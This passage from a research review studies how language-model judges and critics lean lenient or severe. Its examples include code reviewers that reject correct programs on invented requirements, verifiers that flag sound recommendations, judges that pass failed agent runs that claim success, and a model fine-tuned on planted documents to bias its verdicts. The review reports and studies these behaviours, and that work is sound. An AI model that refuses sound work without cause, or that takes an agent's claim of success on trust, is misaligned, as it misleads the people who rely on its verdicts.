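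Instructions to be critical have also affected judges that had no reference answer. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or to declare the solution correct. They compared a basic prompt with an optimised one that told the model to be more critical. On grade-school problems, the optimised prompt led Qwen3-1.7B to locate the error in 22.2% of faulty solutions, up from 17.9%, but to accept just 76.7% of sound ones, down from 96.4%. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 3.9 points on faulty solutions and lost 2.1 on sound ones, and on a harder set it improved on both. Instructions to be critical may therefore make a weak model mostly harsher and a stronger one more careful, although the optimised prompt may have differed in other ways too.

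Imitation and obedience are hardest to tell apart when a prompt describes a whole person. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, gave simulated jurors ideological profiles and collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models on controversial US criminal cases. A juror's ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was. The models may have been imitating people with that ideology or treating the profile as an instruction, and either would produce the same verdicts.

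### An agreeable default

Developers train assistants to be pleasant. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the account by Marks and colleagues, mentions that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. If that warmth carries over into verdicts, a model with no role should be too generous, and any role that displaces the Assistant persona should make it less generous. The role "librarian" might then have much the same effect as "critic".

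Many judges are generous by default. Jain and colleagues had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback is the fault to detect, a judge exactly at those limits has a hit rate of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04, which gives a d' of 1.08 and a criterion of 1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, rejecting 53.5% of it, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its d' was almost the same, at 1.07, while its criterion was only 0.45, so it seems to have caught more bad feedback mainly because its threshold for rejecting was lower.

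Generosity may have been reasonable in that setting. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so if missing invalid feedback is as bad as flagging valid feedback, a judge should flag an item only when the evidence favours a fault by about 12 to 1. The judge at the limits above flags at about 3.7 to 1. It rejects feedback more readily than it should to get the most verdicts right, but is still of little use to a teacher who needs bad feedback caught.

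Judges of computer-use agents show the same tendency. In *OSReward*, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one among the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to pass failed runs that ended with a claim of success. They may have passed such runs because they believed the agent rather than out of politeness. Zhou and colleagues also cite studies in which models too readily accepted solutions written by themselves or by related models. A general tendency to please would not explain why leniency depends on which model wrote the solution.

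Some judges lean strict, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku did in *OSReward*. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes an earlier study of thirteen judges, which found that they generally tended to be lenient, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which language models scored essays lower than people did and penalised minor errors that people overlooked.

The choice of model can affect a judge's leniency more than the prompt does. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models check answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. They defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were wrong acceptances. Switching models changed this share by up to 56.1 percentage points, while a more detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9. These percentages rest on few verdicts, because average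 accuracy was 96.5% on 600 items, or about 21 errors per judge. Still, a role title that corrects one model's leniency could make another model too harsh.

Showing that post-training made a model generous also requires comparing the finished model with its base model, the version before post-training. Cacioli compared two versions of Llama and found that they differed mostly in criterion, but Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found larger changes in sensitivity. He had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Post-training lowered sensitivity (d') by an average of 0.34, even though simple classifiers could still separate the two kinds of text using the models' internal activity. But post-training improved several models' answers when they judged whether negated statements were true. So post-training did more than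 make models readier to say yes, and its effect depended on what they were judging.

Laubrock also told the models how common AI texts were. Base models adjusted their odds by less than this information warranted, and most post-trained models adjusted them by more. If a model takes the title "critic" as a hint that faults are common, post-training might make it overreact to the hint. Laubrock did not test titles, so this is only a possibility.

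### The model's own opinions

A model that leans against a claim may also give arguments for it lower scores. If this causes the tilt, the tilt's direction should depend on the subject and stay the same across roles. The tilt should disappear when the model doesn't lean either way on the subject.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were just one-sentence claims. The claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 received a 1, and the claim that it cannot received a 6. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither offered any evidence. The average gap between such pairs reached 3.4 points.

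Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told the judge to assess rhetoric whether or not it agreed, but none removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. In 35 to 43% of conditions, telling the judge to set its views aside made the gap wider. The researchers also read the judge's explanations for unsupported sentences that had scored 5 or more, and 88% of them mentioned the lack of evidence.

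True claims may really be more persuasive, at least to an informed reader. To rule out this explanation, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. After they trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him, its persuasiveness rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while its ratings for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. When they instead trained the model on 836 critical documents, its rating for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are the largest shifts, and the average shifts they report were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points.

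The experiment shows that training a model to hold a belief is enough to shift its verdicts in favour of that belief. Extra training alone cannot explain the result, because praise and criticism moved scores in opposite directions. The training was heavy, though, with 40 passes over the praising documents and 500 over the critical ones. The experiment also doesn't show where other models' opinions came from.

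Zahraei and colleagues followed the Tulu-3 model through its post-training. With one of their prompts, the gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after the model learned to imitate example dialogues. It grew to 3.29 after the model learned to prefer the better of two answers, and was 3.14 after a final round of reinforcement learning. They attribute the bias to the training data, not the training method. But the data and the method changed together at each stage, so these figures can't separate their effects.

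The models' opinions also affected essay grading and debate judging. When two debaters gave speeches with the same structure about harmful stereotypes, Gemma-2-9b scored the one on the true side 2.22 points higher, and OLMo-3 7B scored it 0.36 points higher. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning increased its gap to 2.86. An arbiter with a strong opinion might therefore appear to resist compromise when it is really favouring the side it already agreed with. Experimenters can reduce this risk by using questions the model is unlikely to have an opinion on, such as how many errors a document contains.

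### Severity inside the network

If severity is a distinct variable inside a model, researchers could check directly whether a role's title changes it. Zhou and colleagues found evidence for such a variable in models that check mathematics.

They had a model check the same faulty solution 16 times and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. The model writes a paragraph about each step, so they recorded its internal activity at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty one. Subtracting the average activity before wrong acceptances from the average before correct rejections gave a "strict" direction, d. They built a "lenient" direction from sound solutions in the same way. To steer the model, they added a multiple of d to the activity h at each paragraph break and restored its original size:

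new activity = |h| × (h + αd) ÷ |h + αd|

Here α is the strength of the push and |h| is the length of h.

In Qwen3-8B, the strict direction reduced missed errors by up to 33.3%, and the lenient one reduced wrong rejections by up to 56.5%. Zhou and colleagues found these maxima by trying many strengths and layers on the same problems, so the effects on new problems may be smaller. Steering also changed the model's explanations. With the strict direction, it could point out an arithmetic error it had previously repeated.

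Pushing every solution in the strict direction caught more errors but also rejected more sound work, as one would expect if the direction mainly controls severity. The direction could also carry some information about which steps are wrong, because Zhou and colleagues derived it from right and wrong verdicts on the same solutions. Dong and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that criterion and sensitivity are separable, because their internal change moved the criterion with no significant effect on sensitivity.

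Zhou and colleagues then used a small classifier to predict whether each solution was correct and steered the model accordingly. They measured success by the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions the model accepted and the share of errors it located correctly. For Qwen3-8B, this score rose from 69.9 to 72.3, with almost no extra computation.

The model was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it wrote its check of that step. That doesn't show a role-stereotype prior, because the model had already read the whole solution and could have noticed the error. To test for such a prior, a researcher could compare activity along the strict direction when the model is assigned the role of "critic" and when it is assigned "librarian", measuring just after the role is named and before the model reads the work. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did this.

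### Experiments that change only the title

The direct way to tell whether a role's tilt comes from stereotype or obedience is to change only the evaluator's title, but no published experiment appears to have done this on work of known quality.

*PeerCheck* (2026) comes closest. Three models reviewed research papers as a professor, a PhD student, an undergraduate or an industry expert. GPT-4o was more generous as an industry expert, while DeepSeek-V3 gave conservative ratings under every persona. The personas also changed what the reviews discussed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, mentioned applications more often as an industry expert. But all four personas were reviewers, so comparing them can't show how a model given the title "reviewer" differs from one given no role. Ratings alone also don't show which persona judged a paper more accurately, which is a particular problem because AI reviewers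 already tend to inflate scores.

One hint that a role's name can matter by itself comes from a party game rather than from evaluation. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) used a game in which one player secretly receives a different word from everyone else and has to work out from the others' clues that they are the odd one out. When this role was called "undercover", DeepSeek-R1 noticed that its word didn't match the others' clues but argued itself out of concluding that it was the odd one out. When the role had a neutral name, the model recognised its position quickly. The study illustrates this with excerpts from the model's reasoning and gives no error rates. The unflattering name made the model deny that it had the role, whereas a model imitating the role would be expected to play it more fully.

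The evidence therefore doesn't separate the effect of a role's stereotype from the effect of obeying instructions. A developer who deletes "be strict" from a critic's prompt but keeps the word "critic" can't predict from published experiments how much of the harshness will remain.

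## Critics asked to find faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained early language-model critics on critiques that people had written of short summaries. When asked for a critique, a critic had to write one even if the summary was perfect. But the researchers also trained the critics to judge separately whether a summary had any flaw and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. A user could therefore check for flaws before requesting a critique, and discard critiques that were judged to be bad.

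Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone. To check whether reviewers were accepting invented flaws, Saunders and colleagues had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw, and then judge the reviewers' critiques. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers considered 71% of the critiques made with help valid, and 73% of those made without it. The extra criticism was therefore about as sound as the rest. However, the reviewers could choose among the model's suggestions, which is easier than getting every suggestion right.

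Two years later OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Training rewarded critiques that the contractors would rank highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than they did.

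The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. They generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

With a larger bonus, the critic wrote longer critiques that missed fewer bugs but included more imaginary ones. This changed its severity, but the training seems to have improved its skill too. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources, CriticGPT found more of the bugs that people had already noticed, and more of its claims were right. Contractors who edited its drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. However, most of its training code contained an inserted bug, and the main tests also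 used code with known bugs, so those tests don't show how often CriticGPT would find fault with a correct program.

Fault-finding can do more damage when a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions, then told it to "find problems with your answer". After one round of revision, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

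That prompt presupposes a problem, so GPT-3.5 may only have been following it. But Huang and colleagues (not the group that simulated a conference) also tried a neutral prompt on other models, telling them that the answer could be correct or incorrect. Llama-2's accuracy still fell from 64.0% to 37.5%. GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 84.0% to 81.5%, a difference of only five answers out of 200, which could be chance. They report no model's results under both prompts, so the results don't show how much harm the leading wording added.

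Later work was more favorable to self-review. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) found that several models could correct themselves when the prompt was neutral and the temperature was zero. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models could notice the errors and recover within the same response. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which helps a critic a great deal. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let two Qwen models reason before checking correct mathematical solutions, the false-alarm rate fell from 18.5% to 6.3% in one and from 23.2% to 5.9% in the other, though the models wrote about 18 times as much text.

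### Code reviewers that must explain and repair

Jin and Chen used more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each with one correct and one buggy program. Five models judged both versions under three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second asked for a verdict and then an explanation, and the third asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was No, an explanation and a corrected program. These are the error rates on HumanEval, in per cent:

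| Model | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: explanation | False alarms: explanation and fix | Misses: verdict only | Misses: explanation | Misses: explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
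| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |

GPT-4o changed the most. The third and longest prompt made it much more severe and apparently no better at telling buggy code from correct code. Between the first prompt and the third, its criterion moved from about −0.65 to −1.68 and its d' fell from about 2.55 to 2.13, with a log-linear correction for its perfect hit rate. On MBPP, its false-alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

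Gemini and Mistral did not follow this pattern. When they had to explain the verdict, both accepted slightly more correct HumanEval programs, and Mistral also accepted twice as many buggy ones. They became harsher only when they had to supply a fix as well. Even that is doubtful for Gemini. When Jin and Chen reran the longest prompt for a later experiment, Gemini's false-alarm rate was 25.0%, almost the same as with the plain question. Claude's rate rose from 36.0% to 46.0%. Differences of ten points between prompts may therefore mean little, but GPT-4o's rate was still 70.7% in the rerun.

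In every prompt, GPT-4o had to give its verdict before any explanation or fix. The instructions themselves must have changed the verdict, because GPT-4o had not yet written a critique that could influence it. A prompt with detailed steps to follow after a No may make No look like the expected answer.

The reviewer's title stayed the same and nobody told the models to be strict, so the experiment shows an effect of the task's format rather than of a stereotype or an instruction to take a particular stance.

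When models wrongly rejected working code, they mostly claimed that it didn't work and rarely complained about style or speed. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these false rejections by the main reason given. In 48.2%, the model alleged a logic error, often without giving an example of an input that would trigger it. Another 14.1% rested on requirements that the model had invented, 13.2% on imaginary errors at boundary values and 11.7% on a misreading of the task.

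Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. An automated check found 61 such cases for GPT-4o, and in 93% of them the model rejected the program but then argued that it was correct. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in most of them it accepted the program but then listed defects. GPT-4o also ran the check, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

### Promised and completed repairs

Jin and Chen asked for the verdict and the fix in the same response. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that this design can't separate the effect of expecting a repair from the effect of a longer output. In one series of experiments, they varied only one sentence, which said what would happen after the audit. Qwen3.6-27B's false alarm rate was 2.8 to 3.2 percentage points higher when the sentence said it would repair the solution only if it reported an error than when the sentence said it would repair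 the solution regardless.

This held for all five wordings of the request and is the opposite of what one would expect if the model were avoiding work. It also resembles Jin and Chen's longest prompt, which demanded a fix only after a No. But the effect is tiny compared with GPT-4o's 47 points, and such promises affected model families differently. They didn't improve the Qwen models' judgement. Whenever a promised repair significantly changed d', d' fell.

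Having already completed a repair had the opposite effect on the model. In the main experiment, an earlier audit and repair of a different problem lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with unrelated text. This shifted the criterion (the model's threshold for reporting a fault), with no detectable change in d' (its ability to tell faulty work from sound work).

Earlier work suggested the reverse, at least when the first audit had found an error. Temkit (2026) found that models' judgements drift towards the tone of the preceding conversation, and drift further after negative messages than positive ones. But when Ministral-3-14B had found and corrected a real error in the first problem, its false-alarm rate fell by a further 4 to 6 points compared with an ordinary audit. The other two models provide weaker evidence. Qwen3.6-27B still ended 37 of its 50 supposed repairs of faulty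 solutions by declaring the solution correct, so the experiment hardly tested the idea on that model.

The effect may not run in the same direction for every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models in advance because their false-alarm rates didn't respond to explicit framing. In one of these models, a completed audit raised false alarms by 1.6 points.

For the models they kept, leniency was mostly an improvement. Under the main wording, completed audits lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points compared with no earlier context, and the hit rate by only 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a team of language-model agents for open mathematical problems, reports a case where leniency led to errors. A critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted versions of an incomplete proof seven times, while a fresh critic rejected every one. This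 was a single problem, and the first critic had seen the proof's history, so its leniency may have had a different cause.

### Accounts of checking that invite suspicion

Chen and colleagues tested whether a reviewer trusts work more when it comes with an account of careful checking. They built 19 tasks from restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service, and an assistant recommends one of four. The recommendation either meets every requirement or fails exactly one, and when it fails one, the models judging it can always see a review that reveals the failure. Five models judged the recommendations, producing 4,551 usable verdicts.

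The account of checking had four levels, ranging from no account to a walkthrough that claimed to have verified the requirement the recommendation broke. The models caught nearly every bad recommendation at all four levels, and in 98% of these cases they named the requirement it violated.

The models instead rejected more of the correct recommendations. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of them without any account of checking and 96% with the most elaborate account. This false-alarm rate also rose by 21 points for Gemma-3-27B, to 58%, and by 22 points for MiniMax-M2.5, to 75%. For two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the rates were already 22% and 26% without an account and rose much less, to 30% and 37%. Neither trend was statistically significant. The study can't show why these two models were steadier, because they come from the same developer and differ from the other models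 in several ways.

Part of the severity was reasonable. Chen and colleagues had told the models to verify claims against the evidence, but in the condition behind these figures the reviews carried no restaurant names, so a model could not tell which restaurant a complaint was about. The models cited this problem in about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that objection and lowered false alarms for every model.

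The labelled reviews are a fairer test, and false alarms still rose with the account of checking, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 5% to 30% for Gemma and from 26% to 54% for MiniMax. The rate stayed about the same for both Opus models. In about half of these false alarms, the model rejected a recommendation because no review positively confirmed one of the requirements.

Chen and colleagues argue that the claims of verification caused the effect, not just the account's length. They note that the longest version was slightly less punishing for Qwen3-Next-80B than the second longest, at 96% versus 98%. This is weak evidence because both rates are close to the maximum. A long account with no claims of verification would be a better test. Either way, the reviewer's role never changed, so the reviewer became more severe in response to context.

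### Critics that approve too readily

A model assigned the role of critic doesn't always find fault. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic reviewed another model's answer before a judge decided whether it was right. For every pair of models, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to correct ones. In 85 to 100% of the mistaken endorsements, the critic had adopted the first model's framing of the problem without checking it. The comparison counts errors, so it depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with, but critics that always objected would be unlikely to produce this result.

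*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports something similar for a model that checked whether mathematical proofs were complete. A stronger model disagreed with it on 17 proofs, and manual inspection found that the checker was wrong on 13. In 10 of those cases, it had accepted a proof that was missing an important step.

Other checkers are too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. These studies found that critics can be too lenient or too strict, but none ran the same model with and without a critic's role, so they can't show which way the role biased it.

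### Severity as a precaution

A missed bug can do much more harm than a false alarm, so it might be sensible for a reviewer to be severe. Jin and Chen's counts allow a rough test. On HumanEval, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix led to 77 more false alarms and four fewer misses. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, this is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one program in ten is buggy, the threshold rises to about 173 times. These ratios depend on just four buggy programs, so they are very uncertain.

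The consequences of mistakes also can't easily explain why the verdicts changed, because a bug does the same damage whether or not the reviewer has to explain it. If those consequences justified GPT-4o's strictness under the longest prompt, GPT-4o was far too lenient under the shortest one.

If a model sets its threshold according to the consequences of false alarms and misses, it should respond when told what those consequences are. Mazaheri and Mazaheri told their models that subtle errors were very rare in solutions of this kind, and that people criticised reviewers much more for false alarms than for misses. False alarms fell by 13.9 points for Ministral and 4.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B, but by only 1.8 points for Qwen3.6-35B, which was not statistically significant. A completed audit of an unrelated problem lowered Qwen3.6-35B's false alarms by 3.6 points. The threshold of at least one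 model therefore responded more to irrelevant context than to explicit information about how rare errors were and which mistakes people criticised more.

A reviewer that flags work as a precaution should often be unsure that there is a fault. Gemma and Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern in Chen and colleagues' study. Both were about 14 to 16 points less confident when they wrongly rejected a recommendation than when they correctly accepted one. Qwen3-Next-80B, the most severe model, was almost equally confident in both cases, reporting an average of 94.4 out of 100 for false alarms and 94.9 for correct acceptances. This suggests that it misjudged the work rather than rejecting it as a precaution, though the scores may instead reflect confidence that rejection was the prudent choice.

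The right amount of severity also depends on who receives the criticism. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the successor to CriticGPT that OpenAI uses on its own code. They accept oversensitive checks while training a code-writing model, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. For a reviewer that addresses programmers, they want each comment to have a high value of

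P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 21%. A comment that would save only 5 minutes is never worth making, even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes as long as it saves. Trivial complaints therefore count as over-criticism even when they are true.

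### False alarms that turn out to be real

A critic may be right to flag an item labelled sound, because the label may be wrong. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". People rechecked the answers in which it reported a problem and, in 24% of these cases, agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% were similarly poor. CriticGPT had therefore found real faults that a person had missed, although most of its reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

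Labels are especially unreliable when they depend only on the final answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic examined 195 solutions that reached the correct answer and rejected the reasoning in 181 of them. Human reviewers checked eight of these rejections and agreed with all of them. A solution can reach the right number through an invented relation or a theorem that doesn't apply, so a high rejection rate doesn't by itself show that the critic was too harsh. Some rejections may still have been too harsh, because about 12% of them concerned facts that the written description didn't settle.

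*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) found bad labels in a different way, by using a numerical test. It studies the translation of mathematical statements into a language that a computer can check. In one dataset, the test flagged 41 translations labeled "correct", and experts found real defects in all 41. A language model that compared the meaning of each translation with the original had overlooked many of those defects.

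The objection is much weaker when people have checked every step of a solution. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used such solutions, and most of the false alarms from Ministral that they read by hand were plainly wrong. In one, the model rated a multiplication as correct but rejected the step for inconsistent "unit isolation". Seven of the 20 complaints about logic were defensible under a stricter reading, but none of the 21 about arithmetic or algebra were. One author did all the reading, and for only one model, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

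Faulty labels can't account for much of Jin and Chen's result either. They used the same programs under each prompt, so any mistaken label was present under all of them. Running the programs on tests overturned most of the rejections, so most can't be explained by real defects that only the longer prompts revealed.

Some disputes over a critic's objections have no clear answer. *ProofCouncil*'s critic rejected one proof at every stage, while human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of using language models for theoretical research, describes a verifier whose false alarms included objections to differences of convention and demands for unnecessary generality. In such cases the critic may have found a real issue but overstated its importance.

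### Code review in daily use

Software teams rarely know which of their programs are sound, so they can't calculate a false-alarm rate. They can try to estimate precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that are right, by tracking how often programmers act on them. OpenAI's reviewer does fairly well on this measure. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at the company change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

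Published figures for other systems are often higher, but they use a standard that is easier to meet. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 54,700 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on open-source projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or reported fixing the problem. By this standard, 37,512 of 53,086 comments were useful, or about 71%. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a resolution rate of 73.8% at the company Beko, but stresses that closing a discussion doesn't show that anyone fixed the fault. A programmer can mark a comment as resolved after deciding to ignore it.

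A change to the code doesn't prove that the comment was right, since a programmer may give in to a mistaken reviewer. The lack of a reply doesn't show whether a comment was right either, and only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments in Cynthia and colleagues' data received a reply. In a sample of these discussions, the most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the programmer had made the criticised choice on purpose.

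*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 proposed code changes and found that projects accepted 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the difference to noisy AI feedback, but the comparison can't establish that. People may have chosen to review the more promising changes, or abandoned the ones that nobody cared enough to look at.

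Noisy reviewers can also miss many real defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) gave review agents 584 code changes, each with a known defect. Even the best agents found only about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), suggests that demanding more thoroughness is not enough. In its tests, agents designed to find every hidden issue could bury the real ones among spurious findings.

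A developer can control this balance with instructions about the reviewer's stance. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer made few, mostly correct comments when its guidelines told it to report only critical and certain problems, and many, less reliable ones when they told it to share as many findings as possible. Giving a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole code base and letting it run programs helped it catch more critical problems and also raise fewer false alarms, which changing the guidelines could not do.

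Programmers' explanations fit this result. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of programmers said that an AI reviewer can make wrong comments because it lacks unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% mentioned missing code or documents from outside the proposed change. To make comments more accurate, 46% gave the reviewer access to more code or documentation, and 34% adjusted the tone of the prompt. Many false alarms in daily use may therefore come from missing information, which a gentler role would not supply.

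## AI reviewers of scientific papers

AI reviewers fit the stereotype of someone who is hard to please mainly in their written objections. Researchers have tested whether they score papers lower than human reviewers do, write more objections and miss few real errors, as the stereotype would suggest.

Some early experiments told AI reviewers what attitude to take. *AgentReview* (2024) simulated a conference in which language models played authors, reviewers and area chairs. It varied one reviewer's commitment, intention or knowledge and kept the other reviewers the same. Most papers received final ratings between 5 and 5.25. When one reviewer was irresponsible or malicious, a second cluster of ratings appeared between 4.25 and 4.5. The prompts described these attitudes, so the lower ratings reflect the instructions rather than the title "reviewer".

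By contrast, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes overly positive and generic feedback as a known limitation of simply asking a model for a review without such instructions. Developers responded by training models on expert reviews or by dividing the work among several models with different specialities.

### Scores beside human ratings

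Much of this research uses data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. In 2026 its reviewers rated each paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A 4 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold, a 6 marginally above it, and an 8 meant a good paper that the conference should accept.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers gave the papers an average rating of 4.3. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-235B, each averaged 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers fairly well, as its ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the human averages. The open models' ratings had almost no relation to the human ones.

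*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large on 165 submissions to one conference, most of them grouped by how well human reviewers had rated them. When the models read only the text, their average scores barely differed between the groups. Adding the figures raised Qwen's averages by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2.

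*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) found that reviews from two of the three newer models it tested were much less generous. It used 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as oral presentations, which are rarer, and matched the groups by topic. The table gives medians for this study and averages for the first two.

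| Papers | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50-paper study, rejected | 3.65 | GPT-5 6.41, Qwen3 7.86, Llama 4 8.03 |
| 50-paper study, accepted | 5.18 | GPT-5 7.29, Qwen3 7.95, Llama 4 8.00 |
| 165-paper study, clear rejections | 3.4 | 7.0 to 7.2 (text only) |
| 165-paper study, clear acceptances | 6.8 | 7.0 to 7.2 (text only) |
| 300-paper study, rejected | 4.0 | GPT-5.4 4, Claude Opus 4.6 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 |
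| 300-paper study, posters | 5.33 | GPT-5.4 6, Claude Opus 4.6 6, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 |
| 300-paper study, orals | 6.5 | GPT-5.4 6, Claude Opus 4.6 6, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from people in how they rated posters and rejected papers, but they rated orals lower. Gemini rated all three groups higher than people did, and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none reliably distinguished orals from posters. The models also used a narrower part of the scale than people did, never giving a 0 or a 10.

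### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model affects the scores. Each study gave its models the same papers and instructions, yet Gemini's median score was two points above those of GPT-5.4 and Claude in every group. Gemini was generous, while Claude was about as severe as human reviewers except on the best papers, so a study that tested only one of them would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose.

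The mix of accepted and rejected papers explains little of the difference between GPT-5's and GPT-5.4's scores. Two thirds of the papers in the 300-paper study had been accepted, compared with 42% in Fichtl and colleagues' 50-paper study. If two thirds of those 50 papers had been accepted, GPT-5's average score would have risen only from 6.8 to about 7.0. Even among rejected papers, GPT-5 gave an average score of 6.4, while GPT-5.4 gave a median of 4.

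That gap could come from the newer model or from the prompt. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had the model write the whole review at once and defined each rating. Fichtl and colleagues had it write the review one field at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, so a flattering summary could have raised the rating. Alharbi asked for a score from 1 to 10. A model may treat 7 out of 10 as an ordinary mark, whereas ICLR's reviewers could not give a 7 and had to decide whether a paper was above or below the acceptance threshold. Running one model with all three prompts would separate these possibilities.

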